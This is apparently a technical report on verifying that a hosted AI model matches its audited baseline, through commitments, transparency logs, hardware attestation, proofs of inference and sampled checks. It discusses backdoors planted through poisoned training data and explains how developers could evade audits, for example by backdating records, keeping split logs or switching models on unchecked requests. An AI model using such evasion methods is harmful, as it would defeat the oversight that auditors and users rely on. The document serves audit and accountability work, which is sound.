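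Random repetition takes little extra compute, but it catches long deviations much more reliably than short ones. If the system repeats 1% of the training steps, a developer who adds 500 undeclared steps has less than a 1% chance (0.99^500) that none of them is repeated. That chance rises to about 37% for 100 undeclared steps and 95% for five. These figures leave out the system's other checks. Repeating more steps makes detection more likely but adds to the compute needed for training.

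Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run at the upper end of that range, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The largest commercial models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Nobody knows yet whether the overhead would stay this low at that scale.

The practical version also relies on a protected program that runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter this program without breaking the record. That assumption is reasonable for their main purpose, helping researchers show that they trained their models as they claim, but it is weaker for a large company that controls all its hardware and has a strong reason to cheat. The scheme also cannot certify a model that outsiders can reach only through an interface. An auditor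 would need at least the final weights, and the full set of checks would also require the training data.

In an earlier project, the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security used a security chip found in most servers to link the inputs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, to the resulting weights (*Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet, 2024). They write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data and models among the problems they had not yet addressed. The second statement is safer to rely on, because a certificate can establish which data went into a model, but someone still has to judge whether the data were harmless.

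### When the fault is older than the baseline

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Someone without access to the developer's systems can plant one by placing harmful text on public websites from which developers collect training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 such documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Employees can also tamper with the data used in later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls.

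If the backdoor is already there when the auditor records the baseline, it becomes part of the baseline. The digest covers the altered weights. The behavioural fingerprint almost certainly misses the backdoor, since the probes would have to include the trigger to detect it. A complete training record would list the harmful documents among the declared data, where they would look like any other text. Every later comparison would correctly show no change.

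Only the audit could have caught the problem, and a question-and-answer audit probably would have missed it. Banerjee and Aarne consider such tests unlikely to find backdoors and expect better results from examining the weights directly, which can often detect backdoors that outside testing misses. This is a reason to give the auditor the weight files during the recording session, when the developer has to make the model available anyway.

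A training record becomes useful once somebody finds a backdoor. Investigators can test the saved checkpoints to see when it first appeared, then search the training data from that period for its cause. They can also identify which other models the developer built from the affected checkpoint. They need the checkpoints and data themselves, which the developer would normally hold. An independent body with the matching commitments could confirm that the developer had handed over the originals.

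## Fixing the record so that it cannot be altered later

Whoever stores a baseline can overwrite it, even if it was taken from the right model. One safeguard is to choose an honest holder. Another, which does not depend on trusting the holder, is to fix the record in public on the day it is made, so that any later change is visible. Fixing the record this way takes several tools, because each leaves a gap that a dishonest developer could use.

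### Commitments

Suppose a developer has a model *m*, meaning all the files of its configuration. The developer picks a long random number *r*, feeds both into a hash function H and publishes the result:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The value *c* is a commitment. Later the developer gives *m* and *r* to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is *c*. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment.

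A commitment has to be binding, which means that the developer can't find a different model and random number that give the same *c*. This follows from collision resistance, which *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) defines as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same output. With SHA-256, a common hash function with a 32-byte output, finding such a pair would take around 2^128 attempts, far beyond any existing computer.

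A commitment also has to be hiding, meaning that outsiders can't work out *m* from *c*. Nobody could guess billions of weights, so a plain digest hides them well enough. A system prompt or a probe is much shorter, so an outsider could hash millions of likely texts and look for a match. Valsorda gives this reason in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* for not publishing plain hashes of email addresses. The random number *r* prevents this attack because the outsider would have to guess it too.

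An auditor can open a commitment only if someone has kept *m* and *r*. Valsorda warns that on his own server, losing the original data would look exactly like refusing to hand over incriminating data. A developer that had changed its model could likewise claim to have lost *r*. The auditor should therefore keep a copy of *r*, and the rules should treat a commitment that the developer can't open as a failed check.

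### Signatures and timestamps

A commitment by itself does not show who made it or when. To show who made it, the developer digitally signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly this record.

Fixing the record doesn't prove that it is true. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats every signed statement about a model as a claim by a named party. If the claim turns out to be false, the customer's remedy is to trust that party less in future.

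A signature doesn't stop the developer from signing a second record. Suppose the developer signs a record of the audited model in March. In June it changes the model and signs a new record dated March. Both signatures are valid because the developer used the same key. A customer who sees only the second record will compare it with the running model and find no difference. A stronger signature algorithm wouldn't help, since the developer is using its own key.

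*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), submitted as a draft internet standard, proposes a much more elaborate scheme with the same weakness. The provider would sign every stage from the training data to each individual answer. But all the signing keys depend on a root key that the provider keeps. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker with this key could forge the entire chain, which means the provider could too.

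A trusted timestamp prevents the developer from backdating the record. The developer sends a digest of the record to an independent timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs both. This proves that the record existed by that time, and the service never has to see the record itself. A developer who wrote a record in June could not get a March timestamp for it unless the service helped falsify the date. Sharif's draft relies on such services for this purpose.

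A developer that already had a cheaper version of the model in March could still get timestamps for records of both versions and later produce whichever one suited it. Both records would be genuine and equally old, so the customer needs some way of knowing that no other record exists.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list to which entries can be added but from which nobody can quietly remove them. If customers accept only records that appear in the log, the developer can still add a second record, but it will appear next to the first, where anyone can see both.

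The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for checking website certificates. Organisations called certification authorities sign these certificates, which tell a browser which key belongs to which website. Someone who is wrongly issued a certificate for a site can impersonate it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs, browsers can refuse certificates that lack evidence of logging, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. The document also notes that the same mechanism would work for any kind of data.

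Software already has something close to a log of baselines. According to Valsorda, Google's Go Checksum Database records the name, version and digest of every package version that Google's download service for the Go programming language encounters. Go's standard download tool checks each package against the log, and package authors don't have to manage any keys.

A log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Take a log with four records, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

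*h*(AB) = H(*h*(A), *h*(B))

*h*(CD) = H(*h*(C), *h*(D))

root = H(*h*(AB), *h*(CD))

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Changing any record would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. For record C, the proof consists of *h*(D) and *h*(AB). A customer hashes C, combines the result with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), and combines *h*(CD) with *h*(AB) to get a root. If this root matches the signed root, C is in the log. The customer does not need to download the other records.

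An inclusion proof needs one 32-byte hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2^20 (1,048,576) records, so a proof in a log of about one million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four records to seven. A customer who kept the old root needs only one more hash, which covers the three new records:

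new root = H(old root, *h*(EFG))

If the operator had edited or removed one of the first four records, it could not produce a hash that made this equation work. Other sizes usually need more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues show that they never need more than the number of levels plus one. For a million entries, that limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Merkle trees also work well for the secret probes of a behavioural fingerprint. The holder can build a tree from 10,000 probes, each with its baseline answers and its own random number, and enter only the root in the log. After using a probe, the holder publishes it with an inclusion proof of 14 hashes. Outsiders can then confirm that the probe and its baseline answers were in the original set, while the unused probes stay secret. This also protects the developer, because a hostile or careless verifier can't invent a baseline answer after seeing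 the current one.

The log is useful only if people can find the relevant entries. Valsorda's server lets people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. He converts addresses to lower case and removes stray spaces, because few users would search for every variant of their own address. A log of models would need a similar rule for names and versions. Otherwise a developer could enter a second record under a slightly different name, and someone watching for the first name would miss it.

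### Different lists for different people

These proofs connect a record to a root, but the operator supplies the root. A dishonest operator could keep two lists, one with the March record for the auditor and another with the June record for customers. Each proof would be valid for the list that person saw. Laurie and colleagues therefore conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Users could catch the operator by comparing the roots they received, but Laurie and colleagues leave the method to others.

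Independent witnesses can make the comparison. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a customer's software can require a minimum number of these signatures before it accepts an inclusion proof.

Once an honest witness has signed one of two conflicting lists, it will refuse to sign the other. Suppose customers recognise *M* witnesses and require signatures from *N* of them. For both lists to be accepted, the number of witnesses who sign both must be at least

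2*N* − *M*

With 15 witnesses and 10 required signatures, the operator would need at least five dishonest witnesses to get two different lists signed. If customers required only seven signatures, the operator could show one list to seven witnesses and the other to the remaining eight, and both lists would get enough signatures even if every witness were honest. The required number therefore has to be more than half of the witnesses.

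Customers and the people who monitor the log also have to rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, points out that if the two groups trusted entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each group a different list without anyone noticing.

Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 devices held by trusted custodians. But one Google team, TrustFabric, runs the network and is the only organisation whose reputation backs it. Someone who distrusts that team can't safely count the devices as 15 separate witnesses. Google also develops AI models, so the network would be an awkward choice for records of Google's own models.

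More organisations could become witnesses fairly cheaply. A witness compares hashes and never sees the model, so a university or consumer group could do the work without access to trade secrets. For the same reason, witnesses can't tell whether a record is accurate. Transparency.dev leaves checking accuracy to monitors who understand the kind of entry being recorded.

### Who holds the record in existing systems

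Meta has an outside company hold the digest of the code for WhatsApp's web version. Meta's *WhatsApp Code Verify* (2022) explains the arrangement from WhatsApp's side, and Silverlock, Allworth and Galicer, in *How Cloudflare verifies the code WhatsApp Web serves to users*, explain it from the holder's. It works as follows:

1. WhatsApp puts a new version of the code on its own servers and sends the digest to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company.
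2. The user's browser downloads the code from WhatsApp.
3. A browser extension gets the digest from Cloudflare over a separate connection.
4. The extension computes the digest of the downloaded code, compares the two and warns the user if they differ.

Silverlock and colleagues explain why the holder has to be separate. Many websites publish a digest on the same server as the download, so an intruder who replaces the file can replace the digest too. If Cloudflare holds the digest, the intruder would have to break into both companies or find a way to send Cloudflare a false one.

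This protects users against outsiders who tamper with WhatsApp's code, but does little to protect them against WhatsApp itself. If WhatsApp released harmful code to everyone, the digests would still match, because WhatsApp supplies every digest and the reference value changes automatically with each update. The system probably makes it harder for WhatsApp to single out one user, because Meta does not know who has installed the extension and would risk a warning if it sent that user different code.

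An AI developer could copy this arrangement by sending its digest to a cloud company, which would help against intruders. But if the developer could replace the digest whenever it liked, it could still hide its own changes. To prevent this, the cloud company would have to keep every earlier digest and make the history public, which amounts to running a transparency log. Unlike WhatsApp's users, who receive the code and can compute its digest, users of a hosted model receive only answers, so they could not compute the digest themselves.

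Developers who release their model files can already use a public log. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a library for signing models, with contributions from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The library hashes each file of a model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs. By default, the library uses Sigstore, a free signing service that enters each signature in a public log called Rekor. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check them against the manifest.

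According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has attached such a signature to every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The extra computing work is modest. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system, which hashes on graphics processors, ran up to 269 times faster than a conventional baseline.

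Model signing mainly guards against tampering by model hubs, the websites that store and distribute models, and by anyone else who handles the files after the developer signs them. Users still have to trust the developer. Google says the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and recommends signing the model as early as possible.

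The log adds some protection against the developer. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the log's purpose as ensuring that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it. This applies to signatures made through Sigstore, but the library also accepts conventional keys, and a signature made with one need not appear in any log. Entries in Rekor's new version have no built-in timestamp, so a developer that wants to prove when it made a baseline would have to add a trusted timestamp.

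Google also claims that the public log makes it impossible to show different users different lists, but Laurie and colleagues found that a public log alone does not rule this out. Outside checks make Google's claim more plausible. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* mentions a monitor at Purdue University that checks that nobody has rewritten the log, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announces a redesign with witnesses built in. How much the witnesses help will depend on who they are and how many signatures users require.

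Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel's research laboratory, comes closest to a log designed for baselines. It uses an extended version of Rekor to store "golden values", the known good digests of a model's files and of the systems that process it. Secure hardware signs a record each time someone transforms the model, and a verifier compares the results with the golden values. In tests that included further training of BERT, a small language model, the system increased training time by less than 8%.

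In Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues count hosting companies, model hubs and model producers among the possible attackers. But they assume that whoever runs the log is honest and keeps accurate golden values, and they expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such logs. If a vendor runs the log for its own models, Atlas depends on the honesty of a company it is supposed to guard against. An independent operator or a set of witnesses would remove most of that conflict.

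| System | Holder of the record | Guards against | Still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Log operators | Certification authorities that issue wrong certificates | Log operators, unless users compare roots |
| WhatsApp Code Verify | Cloudflare | Outsiders who tamper with WhatsApp's code | WhatsApp and Cloudflare |
| OpenSSF model signing | Sigstore's log, if the developer uses it | Model hubs and others who handle the files | The developer |
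| Atlas | A model vendor or an independent operator | Hosting companies, hubs and producers | The log operator and the verifier |

Certificate Transparency is the best precedent for checking a developer's changes to its own closed model. In that system, the certification authority under suspicion submits the records, but someone else keeps the list of them.

### A permanent record can still be false

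A log can give a false record an official appearance. A sceptic could object that this makes matters worse, because the log then preserves the record forever. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that being in a log doesn't make an entry trustworthy, since someone who has taken over a developer's signing identity can log a malicious release in the usual way. A log would likewise have preserved the digest of Volkswagen's cheating software.

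With enough witnesses, a log entry shows that the record is old and that everyone sees the same one, but not that the record came from the audited model or that it describes the model now running.

Another advantage of permanence is that a developer that logs a false baseline can't later withdraw it or claim to have published something else. If an employee or investigator eventually finds the audited files, the log entry becomes evidence against the developer. Valsorda describes a log as a way for an operator to stake its reputation while others take their time to check the entries.

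Someone who knows what the entry should contain still has to check it. Website owners know which certificates they requested, and anyone can download a software package and compute its digest. For a closed model, usually only the developer and the auditor could know the right value, so the auditor has to check the entry against its own notes from the audit session, preferably before the model goes on sale. If both the developer and the auditor signed the entry, customers would know that the auditor had checked it, and the record would be false only if both were dishonest or mistaken.

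The developer could add another record months later, so the auditor has to watch the log for as long as the model is in use and ask about each new entry. Many will have innocent explanations, such as a correction after someone hashed the wrong file. Since nobody can delete the mistaken entry, the correction should refer to it and give the reason. A customer who finds two baselines for the same version with no explanation should not rely on either until the auditor has confirmed which one is right.

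## Tying the running model to the record

A log can permanently record the digest of an audited model, but users of a hosted model still need evidence that their answers come from the audited model. Three methods can provide it.

A chip in the server can sign a statement about the software and weights it has loaded. The provider can attach a mathematical proof that the recorded model produced a particular answer. Or an outsider with a copy of the weights can repeat the computation and check whether the answer matches. All three methods need the provider's cooperation and a trustworthy record to compare against. They differ in whom the relying party has to trust, the resources they require and how much of the configuration they cover.

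### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shuts out whoever operates the machine. Software inside it runs in encrypted memory, which the operating system outside can't read or change. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what is running inside. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

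*σ* = Sign(H(code), nonce)

Here H(code) is a digest of the software, and the nonce is a random number that the verifier picks for this one request. The signing key never leaves the hardware. A check has five steps:

1. The provider's server starts the TEE and loads the software into it.
2. The hardware computes a digest of the software and its startup settings, called a measurement.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement.
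4. The verifier confirms that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement equals a reference value, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The user's software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE that has just passed.

The nonce shows that the attestation is new. Without it, a provider could keep presenting an attestation from before the model changed. The last step matters just as much, because an attestation from one machine is not evidence about answers from another. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe the usual solution, attested TLS, which joins the attestation to the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.

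These steps alone don't verify a model's weights. The hardware measures what it loads at startup, but a server reads the weights from disk afterwards, so an attestation of the startup software alone would look the same whichever weights followed. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, solves this with a Merkle tree. It divides the weight files into 4-kilobyte blocks, builds a tree over them and puts the 32-byte root into the startup settings, which the hardware does measure. A component of Linux then checks each block against the root as the server reads it, and returns an error if the block doesn't match. The attestation therefore covers the weights even though the server loads them later.

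By Tinfoil's own measurements, this makes loading from a fast disk about 80% slower. The delay occurs when the server starts. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the model answers at full speed.

The same method can cover a system prompt or a settings file. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a service with a public attestation policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. The attestation would still not cover a filter on a separate machine or the router that decides which server handles a request.

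A measurement only identifies the software. Shiina and colleagues point out that a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't restrict what the program inside it sends over the network. So someone has to read the code and confirm that it answers requests with the measured model instead of sending them to another model elsewhere.

### Whoever supplies the reference values holds the baseline

RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards, names the parties to an attestation. For a hosted AI model, they would be:

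| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The provider's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The developer or an auditor |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | The customer's software or a verification service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A user, customer or regulator |

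The reference value provider is the party that holds the baseline. A developer in this role can replace the audited model and give the verifier the new model's measurement as the expected value. The customer then sees a pass with genuine signatures, but that pass is no better evidence than the developer's own report of "no change".

If the verifier instead accepts only the measurement in a log entry that the auditor also signed, the replacement model fails the check. This works best when the weights have their own digest, because serving software needs frequent security fixes and each fix changes the overall measurement. Tinfoil keeps separate images for the serving software and each model, so an auditor could require a fixed root for the weights while someone else reviews changes to the code.

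With Tinfoil's service, users of an open-weight model don't need to trust a holder of the fingerprint, because anyone can download the weights, compute the root and compare it with the attestation. For private weights, the owner builds the image and supplies the root. Users can then see that the root stays the same from day to day, but they can't tell whether it ever belonged to the model that passed an audit.

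Apple holds nearly every role in Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests its phones and computers send to its servers. It designs the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and decides which software is acceptable. Apple publishes the software images, and Zhou and colleagues describe the system as combining them with attestation and keeping no data between requests. An outsider who has saved an old image can compare it with a new one, so Apple isn't the only holder. But Apple still decides when a new image becomes the approved one, and a published image doesn't show that anyone independent has tested the model.

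### Attesting the audit as well as the service

An auditor can also use the same hardware to create the record. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other, where the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the auditor its tests.

The developer and the auditor encrypt their material and send it to a trusted execution environment (TEE) after verifying what software it runs. The TEE tests the model and publishes a single result in a transparency log, with an attestation that ties the result to digests of the model, the test code and the test data. When the developer later deploys the model in another TEE, that TEE computes the digest of the weights and stops if it differs from the audited digest in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the audit result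 and the prompt, so a user who gets a harmful reply can take it to a regulator.

This covers the whole path from the audit to the individual answer, and no one has to take a baseline from the developer on trust. An optional step for models too large for the TEE weakens this assurance. The TEE first produces a compressed copy and attests that it came from the original. The auditor tests the copy, but the developer deploys the original, so a match shows only that users have the model from which the audited copy was made. It does not show that the two behave alike, and the tests below suggest some caution about assuming that they do.

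Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on the graphics processor, making it about 110 times slower and 48 times as expensive. Most of the difference came from the lack of a graphics processor. The TEE's protection roughly doubled the cost, since the compressed model cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens on an ordinary processor without it.

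Newer hardware has largely removed that obstacle. In measurements that Zhou and colleagues cite, the protected mode of NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors slows most language model requests by less than 7%, and the slowdown approaches zero for larger models. But Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this protection still didn't extend across several graphics processors working together, which the largest models need.

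Bicakci's proposal applies attestation to individual decisions. Suppose a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. It wants to keep the scoring rubric secret so that applicants don't tailor their applications to the model. But a rejected applicant should be able to find out whether the agency used the model and rubric it had declared.

For every application, the TEE would sign a record containing hashes of the submitted document and of the cleaned-up text the model read, the measurement of the model and rubric, the time and the output. An outside auditor or appeals board would compare the measurement with a manifest, a list of approved values. They wouldn't need to see the weights, and they could examine a decision months after the agency had moved to another model.

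The manifest is the baseline here. If the agency writes it alone and can edit it, an appeal can confirm only that the agency ran what the manifest now lists. Bicakci's design includes an audit log that reveals tampering, and the agency should record the manifest in that log before the first application arrives. Bicakci also notes that an attestation doesn't show that the evaluation was fair or scientifically sound.

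### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation moves trust from the developer to the company that makes the chip and vouches for its keys. Most customers will also leave the checking to a verification service, and a dishonest service could report a match when there was none. In the Amazon prototype, one company supplied the hardware, the signing keys and the cloud.

Researchers have repeatedly found physical weaknesses in TEEs, a particular concern when the monitored party owns the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each relying party can choose which to trust. Anyone faking a result would then have to fake the same one on every TEE. But each additional TEE also holds the weights and the secret tests, so a break in any one would expose both.

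Attestation also depends on which chips the developer uses. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation works only on particular graphics processors, and not on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium. A developer that runs its service on several kinds of chip could attest to only some of its answers.

### Proving an answer without trusting the hardware

A proof of inference needs no special chip. The public values are the commitment *c* to the recorded model, the prompt *x*, the answer *y* and the seed *s* for the model's random choices. The provider proves that it knows weights *W* and a random number *r* for which

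*c* = H(*r*, *W*) and *y* = F(*W*, *x*, *s*)

*F* is the exact procedure that turns weights, prompt and seed into an answer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about *W*. Real systems use commitments with more structure than a plain hash, but they prove a statement of this form. The seed has to come from somewhere other than the provider, because a provider who could choose the random numbers could pass off many different texts as the model's answer.

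The verifier can check this without repeating the work. A language model's computation is a very long series of additions, multiplications and table look-ups. The prover commits to all the intermediate results and translates the claim that every step is correct into a claim that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier tests them at one point chosen at random from *N*, a false claim survives with a probability of at most

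*d*/*N*

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, draws most of these points from a set of about 2^124, so the risk from any one test is negligible.

Until recently, the computation required limited these proofs to small models. zkLLM (2024) handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a single inference with a 7-billion-parameter model.

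In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its reported speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster.

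| System | Largest model reported | Proving speed | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | About 110 tokens a second | Yes, but not the architecture |

A start-up called Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model, according to Infobae, but hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the company labels these benchmarks as alpha results.

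The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the proofs cover different things. According to Solberg, who is comparing a rival system with his own, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token the model ranks highest after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg says his own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random choices and the point at which the model stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens.

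### The integer version of the model

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. On a machine that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 100.8, and that rounds to 101. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. A small difference can change one word of the output, and every later word may then differ.

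Whole numbers avoid this problem, but the integer model isn't quite the one that companies serve today. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point models matched the integer model's first choice at every token. This is about what one should expect. According to Solberg, FlashProve's first choice differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, the chance of a perfect match over 100 tokens would be 0.932^100, or less than 0.1%.

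An honest provider therefore has to serve the integer version of the model, because it can't use that version to prove answers from the ordinary one. The auditor has to test the integer version and record the baseline from it, since a safety audit of the original would no longer describe exactly what users get. The loss of quality looks tolerable. On two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Solberg found the integer model within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on a set of school mathematics problems.

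Cost is a larger obstacle. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time an efficient server needs for the same text, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own integer model, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Large providers will not multiply their computing bills by 50 to prove every answer, but they could prove a small sample.

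Proofs may also expose a model's weights. Solberg estimates that Sable would reveal closed weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he intends it for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about them.

Song, an independent researcher with no part in Anthropic's project, tries to prove that answers came from the ordinary floating-point model. The provider commits to its real weights, hidden system prompt and number formats, and a proof then checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation within a rounding tolerance. This would fit existing services much better, but with the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, but it is much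 weaker against a developer that wants to hide a small change and doesn't mind paying for the computing. The full proof has so far run on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

### Repeating the computation with a copy of the weights

An outsider who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again on the finished text. This is faster than generating the answer, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. Rounding prevents the outsider from reproducing the provider's numbers exactly, so the check is statistical. As with a behavioural fingerprint, the outsider needs a tolerance, which must be wider than the normal variation between machines and narrower than the effect of a real change.

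In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider records a compact summary of the model's intermediate results while generating an answer. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a text of 1,024 tokens, compared with about 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. The verifier recomputes the intermediate results and checks that they are close enough to the summary. In the paper's own tests across different hardware, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

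*DiFR* (2025) describes two versions of its check. One compares intermediate results and can detect small errors from a single token. The other uses only the text and the seed and lets the provider keep its serving software as it is, but it needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to reach a reliable verdict.

An invented example shows why it needs so many. Suppose a change to the model shifts some score by 0.05 standard deviations per token. The random error of an average over *n* tokens is 1/√*n* standard deviations. With 100 tokens the error is 0.1, twice the size of the shift, so the shift is too small to detect reliably. With 10,000 tokens the error is 0.01, a fifth of the shift. But averaging over a large batch gives a verdict only on the batch as a whole. If one conversation out of 50 came from a different model, the other 49 would dilute the signal.

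The relying party has to trust the outsider to run the comparison and report the result honestly. The outsider needs the weights, the complete prompt including any hidden instructions, and for some methods the seed. Song considers this a decisive objection, because an ordinary customer of a closed model has none of them. The objection doesn't apply to an auditor with privileged access, although who should hold a copy of the weights is a difficult question. Users may also object to an auditor reading their conversations. The developer could ask for their consent, or the auditor could send its own prompts through ordinary customer accounts.

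For verifiers without the weights, *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value of a computation, and the verifier asks to see a few of them along a random path through the model, and the weights that connect them. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification about 12 milliseconds. However, each check reveals some of the weights and examines only a tiny part of the computation.

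### How many answers to check

Proofs and recomputation are both too expensive, or too intrusive, to apply to every answer. Random checks can still reveal a great deal. If a share *q* of all answers comes from another model, the chance that *n* random checks miss every one of them is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. The number needed grows as the share falls:

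| Share of answers from another model | Chance of missing all, 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | 0.004% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5.0% |

With sampling, a large provider could easily produce proofs every day. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 47 minutes on one graphics processor, and the proofs would fill 5.6 gigabytes.

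The calculation holds only if the provider has fixed all its answers before anyone draws the sample. If the provider knows in advance which requests the verifier will check, it can use the recorded model for those and another for the rest. The same problem arises when a developer sees the audit tests before committing to its model, and the remedy is similar. At the end of each day, the provider could build a Merkle tree from all prompts and answers and publish the root. The verifier would draw the sample only after that, using random numbers that nobody could have predicted.

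The list also has to be complete, or a provider could leave out the answers it doesn't want anyone to check. Users' software could guard against this by requesting inclusion proofs for the answers it received. Even if only a small fraction of users did this, large omissions would be risky for the provider.

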